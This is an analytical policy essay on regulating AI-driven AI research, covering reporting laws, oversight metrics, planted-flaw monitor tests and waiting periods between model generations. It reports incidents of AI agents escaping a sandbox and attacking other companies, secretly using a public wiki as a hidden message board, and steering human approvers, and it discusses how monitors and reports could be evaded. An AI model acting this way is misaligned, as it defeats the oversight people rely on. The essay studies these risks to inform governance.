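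Regular contributors were meanwhile submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35 percent of its earlier level, so the decline could mean that reviewers were spreading the same amount of attention over more code. That would still mean less scrutiny per line, but comments are only a rough sign of understanding, and open-source projects may not resemble work inside a frontier laboratory.

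A trial would require little labor by the industry's standards. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits over three months, with no penalties, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time. They would want separate auditors to agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings. They concede that if everyone passed, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. To address this, auditors could also question some employees about projects they had not worked on. If those employees passed too, the audit would need to be harder.

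The larger objection is that a comprehension rule limits automated research to the pace at which people can learn what it has produced. That limit is the purpose of the rule for people worried about losing control, but it gives a company whose competitors have no such rule a strong reason not to adopt one voluntarily. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits. They want governments eventually to require the audits, with accredited outside auditors, after a successful trial.

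## What must developers report, and what should they have to?

Existing laws require AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They cover automated research only where it creates one of those risks or causes one of those incidents. No law yet requires a company to show that its staff understand their own research.

### The laws so far

California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to decide which models count, with the drawbacks that brings for automated research.

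| Law | Who must report | Regular reports | Incident deadline | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Public safety framework; public report on each released model; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services (law enforcement for the 24-hour reports) |
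| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Public safety framework; public report on each released model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Safety framework and a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

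Illinois has also followed California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice, describes their shared approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.

SB 53 covers models that a company hasn't released. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessments" of that risk, by default every three months. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that seldom assesses its internal use has little to summarise. The law exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests.

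The California Assembly's committee analysis of the bill gives the two deadlines for reporting incidents, which apply to every frontier developer. Only large developers face a civil penalty for breaking the law, of up to $1 million per violation. Last summer, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. According to IFP, both states' frameworks apply to internally deployed models, but neither requires developers to disclose anything specific to automated research. Under either law, Anthropic could have chosen not to disclose the rapid rise in its AI-led work.

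The EU's rules come closer to addressing AI that helps train AI. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for its signatories: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

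But these duties apply to models on the European market. One of the Act's recitals excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether that exempts an unreleased model whose main job is to help build the next commercial one. A company could argue that the internal model isn't part of any product, and the Commission could reply that the product wouldn't exist without it.

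### An incident that nobody had to report

IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its unreleased models escaped their sandbox and attacked other companies.

The explanation lies in how California defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
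- A catastrophic risk comes true. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

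Nobody was reported hurt in July, which rules out the first and third. The fourth comes closest, but a company could say that its models had hacked their way out without deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't *materially* raise the risk of a catastrophe. The company decides this first, and the state may never learn that the question came up.

A better definition of a reportable incident would depend on something a company can establish within hours, such as an internal model gaining unauthorised access to a computer outside the company, rather than on the likelihood of an eventual catastrophe, which people can reasonably disagree about for months. The EU's Code, with its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, comes closer to this, though it may not apply to unreleased models.

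OpenAI eventually published a good deal about the July incident, but voluntary disclosure can be slow. Pistillo and colleagues cite a September Fortune report that OpenAI agents had secretly used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors. IFP picks out three duties in the bill that would apply to internal models. Developers would have to describe in their public frameworks how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Finally, they would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

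This is a faster, national version of California's approach. The federal government would learn about risks the company had already identified, but not how much of the research AI was doing.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The bill mentions effects that could shorten the time needed to develop more capable systems.

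"When unprompted" is a strange condition here, because nearly all AI research agents now in use are doing work that a person or another agent prompted. Read literally, the clause would exclude a model that did months of research on request but include one that tuned a training script without being asked. The drafters may have meant an ability that appears without special effort by testers to bring it out. If so, they should say that explicitly, because a company's lawyers could rely on the literal reading.

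Neither bill has become law. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on AI safety rules, which is why states are acting.

### What California may add

California is the most likely place for reporting requirements to change in 2027. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18. They include wider incident reporting and "transparency into automated AI R&D", according to the governor's release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues write that the agency also recommended requiring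 reports similar to the automation levels that Anthropic already publishes.

The agency can't impose any of this itself. Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a law after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

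Two bills followed on December 7. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which her office's page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists as co-sponsored by Secure AI Project and Encode AI. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would amend SB 53 to treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Many of SB 53's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so a company's internal-use summaries would then have to cover self-improvement even if nobody at the company connected it with weapons or cyberattacks.

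Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more specific. It would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing resources between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Anthropic, the most open company, dropped a similar check from METR's study partway through and has so far declined to let outsiders verify this information. The bill would make that verification compulsory. The legislature starts work in earnest on January 4, and both bills could change a lot before a vote.

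### A filing system borrowed from the stock market

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed proposal for regular reporting. It is a blueprint for federal law, not a bill, and borrows from the rules for American public companies, which file accounts every quarter and report major events within days.

Under ARI's plan, a handful of well-funded frontier developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research. If a company discovered a material shift between reports, it would have four business days to file a notice. The reports would rely mainly on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Estimates that only the company can make, such as how many researchers' hours its agents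 are worth, could supplement these figures but not replace them.

Each filing would also report on human review, using a fixed test with four conditions:

1. People can intervene in a system's outputs before they enter the wider research process, and they do.
2. The volume and speed of the outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action properly.
3. The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
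4. The review procedures give people material control over what the system decides.

Anthropic would almost certainly fail the second condition today, and so would any company running thousands of agents. ARI's plan would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but it would protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. It would also guarantee that no company is penalised for a truthful disclosure alone, including a disclosure of this failure. However, the findings could lead to heavier reporting duties and inform the next set of federal safety standards, so a company might still be worse off for reporting honestly.

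The hardest term to define in the plan is "material". Anthropic's AI-led share rose by about 25 percentage points in 26 weeks, or roughly one point a week, so no single week would look like a material change. The quarterly reports would catch this kind of drift, since each would show a rise of 12 or 13 points, but a regulator should also define a material change as a cumulative amount since the last filing. Otherwise a company could go from modest to extensive automation between two filings without having to notify anyone.

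### What Apollo Research wants companies to measure

ARI's plan still relies heavily on measures of how much work AI does. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in November 2026, argue that such measures have little remaining use. When AI already writes more than 90 percent of the code, a rise to 95 percent reveals little. They want companies to report on whether people can still catch mistakes and still make the important decisions.

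"Handoff" is their name for the process by which companies pass AI research to AI agents. Agents take over *execution*, such as writing code and preparing data. They take over *review*, which means monitoring other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. They also take over *decisions* about what to research and whether to take consequential steps such as a large training run. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or approval.

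According to Pistillo and colleagues, people now do almost none of the execution themselves, while decisions have shifted to AI the least and review falls in between. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, which is only one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million. Staff read about 50 of these, or at most one in a million (0.0001 percent) and perhaps half that. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's voluntary reporting implies that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

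These percentages do not measure danger. Most agent activity is routine, and there is too much of it for people to read. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read them. A legal minimum share for human review would either be too low to matter or so high that it stopped the work. It matters more whether the 50 transcripts that reach a person are the ones that most need checking. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively tested its summarising and human-review steps.

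#### Planted flaws

The first measure is meant to answer that question. Testers would hide flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, across all the company's agent activity, then count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

Suppose testers plant 200 flaws. The monitors flag 180 of them, but the automated filters that sort the flags pass only 120 on to staff, who recognise 100. Staff also notice four of the other flaws without a flag. The company has caught 104 and missed 96, a miss rate of 48 percent, even though its monitors flagged 90 percent of the flaws. Companies have so far tested mainly the monitors. Apollo has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test one of Anthropic's monitors and one of OpenAI's, but no company has published a comparable test of the staff who review the flags.

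American regulators already require such tests in other fields. Airport security officers see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner already knows. Pistillo and colleagues concede that planted-flaw tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo would be an obvious candidate to run the tests. That potential conflict of interest is a reason for somebody else to design the rules, but it doesn't cast doubt on the method.

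#### Time from flag to fix

The second measure is how long a problem lasts, which is the total time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to shut down the run. Anthropic reports that reviews almost always happen within a week.

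Pistillo and colleagues' main worry is a sudden surge. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and staff can review 50 a week, then:

time to clear the backlog = 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 weeks

That is nearly two years, during which the agents could go on causing trouble and setting off more flags.

As a forecast, this is too pessimistic. In an emergency, a company would move people from other work, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, and a team that reviewed 1,000 flags a week would need five weeks. Thousands of flags might also have a single cause, in which case stopping one run could resolve them all. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, and its AI filters reduce that number before any person sees them. Another 5,000 raw flags would add only 5 percent to an ordinary week. The 100-week figure applies only if all 5,000 get through the filters and need human review.

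The calculation is still a good reason to collect the number. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people they could put on review in an emergency, and a response time that lengthens as flags increase would be an early warning that staff were overwhelmed. Companies could shorten the time artificially by letting AI agents close flags, so Pistillo and colleagues would have them report those cases separately, along with how long each took.

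#### Who decides

The remaining measures concern decisions. For decisions about what to research, companies would report the automation level of each category of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also report which resources agents can use without asking for approval, above all how much computing power they can use for their own experiments. This matters because an agent that picks its own experiments can do little good or harm with almost no compute.

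For approving consequential steps, companies would report three things:

- **Which decisions they reserve for people.** Candidates include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model internally, weakening the monitoring of agents and shutting agents down. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't specified which.
- **How often people reject a bad proposal.** Testers would slip flawed proposals in among the agents' real ones and count how many the approvers overrode.
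- **Any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.**

The second of these matters most, because a person's approval doesn't show that they thought about the decision. In a recent trial by Anthropic researchers, each participant had an AI agent secretly instructed to favour a particular option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than this figure suggests. But a company that relied on human approval alone would have little idea how much the agent had influenced the decision.

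Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, to set up a task force that would turn these measures into a first official standard. Companies could report confidentially to the government, include the information in the public documents that state laws already require, or do both. Outside assessors would check the reports. The proposal is easier to adopt than a new statute because a standard could be ready before any legislature decided to enforce it, but companies could ignore the standard until one did.

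### Should reporting be compulsory?

IFP agrees that the public should know much more, but would make less of the reporting mandatory. It wants companies to share data about automation voluntarily, including how they use staff and compute, how often people review AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. It wants Congress to legislate only on managing risk, by requiring companies to disclose their safety frameworks, report incidents to the government, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how they intend their models to behave.

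IFP supports voluntary sharing partly because companies have done it before. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how computing power, data and design affect performance. IFP thinks that employees and industry bodies could revive this norm. It also argues for policies that would do little harm if automated research proves less dangerous than people fear. A long list of compulsory statistics could easily fail to meet that standard, and many of the numbers would be out of date within a year.

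ARI argues that disclosure must be "mandatory and uniform" because the evidence on whether automated research leads to runaway progress or stalls comes from internal deployments, which companies have strong incentives to keep private. Pistillo and colleagues also doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

The past year's disclosures support ARI on this point. Companies have disclosed more than anyone could have required, but nobody can compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's. Voluntary disclosure also depends on companies continuing to find it useful. A company that publishes its AI-led share while the number is impressive may stop when it becomes embarrassing, which is when a government would most want it.

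IFP is more persuasive about the scope of a mandate. Its wish list includes what data a company trains on and how much each technique contributes to progress. Forcing companies to report all of that would be expensive and intrusive, and a regulator doesn't need it to find out whether people still check the agents' work. A short mandatory list covering human review, decisions reserved for humans, agents' compute and automation levels would address most of the concern about lost oversight. The rest could stay voluntary for now.

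### Public or confidential?

Public reports let people outside government find mistakes. The dispute over METR's figures is an example, though outsiders could challenge only what Anthropic had allowed METR to publish. A confidential report goes to an agency that might lack the staff to analyse it or the political backing to act on it.

However, some of the most informative figures are also the most useful to rivals, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. Publishing them could therefore speed up the dangerous race that disclosure is meant to slow. Confidential filing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an agency holding every leading laboratory's research secrets would be a prime target for foreign spies.

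IFP doesn't think commercial secrecy is a strong objection to reporting in most cases. It argues that most or all frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical measures well, and that the public interest in how a company automates its research outweighs the harm to the company. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

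Existing and proposed laws protect companies' confidential information. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Under ARI, the filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public would see only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report combining all the companies' data.

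ARI's division seems about right, because very little of the information about oversight is a trade secret. Publishing the share of planted flaws that a company misses, or the time it takes to stop a misbehaving agent, would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a rival train a better model. The details of which flaws got through should stay private, because they might help an attacker. Compute budgets and the sources of recent progress are more commercially sensitive, and a government could learn what it needs about them in confidence. SB 27 would make the split of compute public every month, which goes further than ARI would, though three broad categories reveal little about what a company is researching.

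### How companies could game the reports

Any reported number gives a company a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. Labels that say what compute was used for are easy to manipulate. A system that grades a model's answers, for example, can make the model both safer and more capable, and a company that wanted to look responsible could report all the compute spent on it as risk mitigation. Independent verification would help only if the rules stated how to classify work that improves both safety and capability.

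Incident counts are worse, because they can penalize companies for being honest. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents in a year. If one monitors well and reports 40, while the other monitors poorly and reports five, the second looks eight times as safe. Planted-flaw tests partly correct for this by showing how much each company would have missed, which is a reason to publish the two figures together. ARI's protection for truthful disclosure also helps, since a company that expects punishment for every incident it finds will soon look for fewer.

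A company could also warn staff before a planted-flaw test, or take on extra reviewers for that week. This would be harder if outside testers chose the dates. A company could still lie, and governments depend heavily on people inside the company to report it.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Employees need reasonable grounds for their belief, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. IFP thinks these protections could cover automated research.

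The protection has two gaps here. First, it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team might not qualify, though they could well be the first to notice that nobody was reading the agents' code. Second, much of what would worry such an engineer is neither illegal nor plainly catastrophic. For example, no law forbids a company from letting AI approve its experiments. But a false statement about this in a compulsory report would be illegal, so a reporting duty would also give employees a clear violation to report.

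The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection nationwide for whistleblowers who disclose security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it. The EU's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

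ARI would let a whistleblower's disclosure trigger a government examination of the company. This would give one well-placed employee much more power, but it still depends on someone knowing what is happening. As companies hand review and decisions to agents, fewer employees will have seen enough to report anything. Developers should therefore also have to report how many staff they have and how many of them supervise agents.

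## Should a new model have to wait before it helps build the next?

A government could learn from company reports how far AI has taken over AI research, but reporting alone wouldn't slow that research. Some people inside and outside the industry now want pacing, which would slow it without stopping it. Their most concrete proposal is a waiting period. For a fixed time after training a new model, a company could not use it to improve later ones.

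### From an open letter to draft laws

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down first. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

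IFP objected that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims and that many different policies would fit their request. Both criticisms are fair, though the vagueness probably helped gather signatures. People who disagreed about particular limits could still agree that governments should be able to impose them.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

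Amodei had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

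Washington showed less enthusiasm than the industry. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably within days, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
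- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
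- Companies could not train or deploy models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

To block a training run, officials would have to decide that it was too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that such decisions will be contested because the science of risk assessment is still immature. Lifland supports giving officials this power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. A waiting period would avoid much of this dispute, because officials would need to establish only that a model was significantly more capable than the last and when its training had ended.

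California may legislate first. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reported the introduction of SB 27. The bill would impose a waiting period from April 1, 2027, cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers could spend on frontier AI research, and require monthly reports on computing resources. It leaves the length of the waiting period and the percentage blank. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill but would not have a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

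### What Anthropic has done on its own

When a new Anthropic model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This wait is much shorter than the one Amodei proposed for the law. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

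Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company used the time to move people into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, were following. These moves may well slow Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because the staff won't return to capabilities work when it ends. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

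### Moving staff and chips to other work

IFP would manage the pace of research without a fixed wait. Once a company crossed one of IFP's if-then thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of the riskiest research.

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents working on training methods when it crosses a threshold. It might keep 3,000 on that work and move the other 7,000, along with the chips they run on, to alignment research, defences against cyberattacks and new products based on existing models. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. IFP wants to prevent a leap like the one that came with Claude Mythos from happening every day.

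IFP also worries that if nobody plans ahead, the public could respond to a serious accident by demanding crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. These would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

IFP relies on incentives but doesn't establish how large they would have to be. A company in a close race would want a lot in return for taking chips off its most valuable project. IFP also leaves open which activities to cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go. A waiting period is cruder, but officials could impose one before they had agreed on which research was dangerous. The two approaches could also reinforce each other. If a company's best model can do only safety work and serve customers for two months, the company has a good reason to put more chips into those two uses.

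### How much time a wait buys

A 75-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 75 days, because researchers can carry on with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the older one does. During a wait of *w* days, researchers do *w* days' work at the old pace. With the new model, they would have finished the same work in *w*/*s* days, so the next model arrives late by the difference:

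delay = *w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. The table gives the delay in days for other cases. The 75-day figure is the midpoint of Amodei's range.

| Speed-up from the new model (*s*) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
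| 2 | 7 | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| 5 | 11 | 48 | 60 | 72 |

Because *s* compares one model with the one just before it, it would be a mistake to use METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as the value of *s*. That estimate compares two periods, during which Anthropic introduced several models. If five successive models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have made research about 1.15 times as fast, and a 75-day wait would set research back by only about ten days.

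The delay grows with *s*, so a waiting period has little effect while each model is only slightly better for research than the last, but a much larger effect if progress starts to accelerate out of control. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating.

The formula covers only one generation of models, and the delays add up over several generations. It also assumes that the next model needs at least *w* days of work at the old pace. If it needs only 30 days and *s* is 2, a 75-day wait delays it by 15 days, not 38, because researchers finish the work with the older model before the wait ends. But they can't use the new model right away, because it has its own waiting period. Researchers could end up several generations behind their company's best model, and each further generation would widen the gap in speed.

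Companies would also adapt to a waiting period. They could save the hardest problems until it ended, or split a large improvement into small steps so that no single model counted as significantly more capable.

The largest omission is the benefit of a wait to safety work. Even at *s* = 1.25, when a 14-day wait delays progress by less than three days, evaluators get a full 14 days to look for dangerous tendencies before the model can influence its successor. Safety researchers can also use the new model during the wait. If it doubles their speed too, they do 28 days' worth of work at the old pace while capabilities researchers do 14.

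### Estimates over several generations

The AI Futures Project has simulated the effect of repeated waits. Lifland assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. The wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait postpones the first by two weeks and the second by four. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

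Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, look further ahead, to superintelligence. They find that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are longer than the waits because each new model has to wait in turn. At *s* = 2, a 60-day wait adds 30 days per generation, so by the formula, 126 days corresponds to about four generations. Gould and Bostock's results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because they used the AI Futures Project's model.

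Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the run can start in January with whatever improvements the researchers have found since November. His estimate can't be compared directly with the formula, which gives the delay to the next model, or with the simulated 14-day wait, which applies repeatedly.

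### Is the delay too small to matter?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait that Anthropic offers almost indescribably inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

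Häggström's assumption that progress halts during each wait is too favorable to Anthropic. If researchers keep using the older model and *s* is 2, six waits delay progress by 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure of 37.

Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. That is a good argument for a testing period but a poor one for a slowdown, and Amodei's own standard was an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods would not add that much time. They find that a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since each day of a 60-day wait produces less delay than each day of a 14-day one. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could lengthen the wait that far, and the power to block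 training could add more time, but neither guarantees a one-year delay.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. The formula supports his case here, since at *s* = 1.25 a 75-day wait would set Anthropic back only about 15 days per model. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 15 days would hurt Anthropic but would not put it out of the race. The setback becomes much harder to bear as *s* rises and the delays accumulate. Anthropic could therefore go well beyond 14 days now, while the setback is small, and learn how to run a longer wait before the setback grows. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the present steps to cost much.

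Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. In the meantime, he favours capping the compute that companies spend on AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Californian bill combines such a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait is most useful after AI has automated the research, as the formula also implies.

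### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, often by keeping out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on the same day for strict limits. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

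People outside the White House share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in the lead could benefit from rules that made it harder for others to catch up.

A waiting period is poorly suited to protecting leading AI companies from competition. If the company with the best model has to wait while a weaker rival does not, the rival can catch up. If both must wait after every significant improvement, the leader stays ahead but gains no further advantage. The charge of protecting leading companies applies better to testing, audits and embedded evaluators, because they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies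 at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not one that is about to challenge the leaders.

Two other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want a single weak national rule and protection from liability.

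Sacks argued in September that companies could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies can slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic has done to a small degree. But liability takes effect only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to a company. If a model quietly corrupted its successor's training, the harm might not appear for years, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the company could pay. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

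The charge does give lawmakers a good reason not to let the companies choose the length of the wait or write its exceptions.

### What would people lose?

If future models would cure diseases, slower progress would delay those cures. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. IFP also warns against taking any decision to slow AI lightly.

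A waiting period would preserve most of today's benefits, because companies could still sell a new model to hospitals and laboratories before using it in their own AI research. Only the benefits of later models would be delayed, by about 15 days per generation with a 75-day wait and *s* = 1.25. Critics can't easily argue both that this delay is too short to improve safety and that it is long enough to cause many deaths, unless they think the testing is worthless.

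The objection is more serious for long waits. If a cure for a common cancer were delayed by a year, many people would die, and supporters of pacing should count those deaths. They can reply that a catastrophe, or the public backlash after one, would delay such cures for longer. Nobody can reliably estimate either side of that comparison, which is a reason to start with a short wait and make an agency justify each extension.

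### What counts as helping to build the next model?

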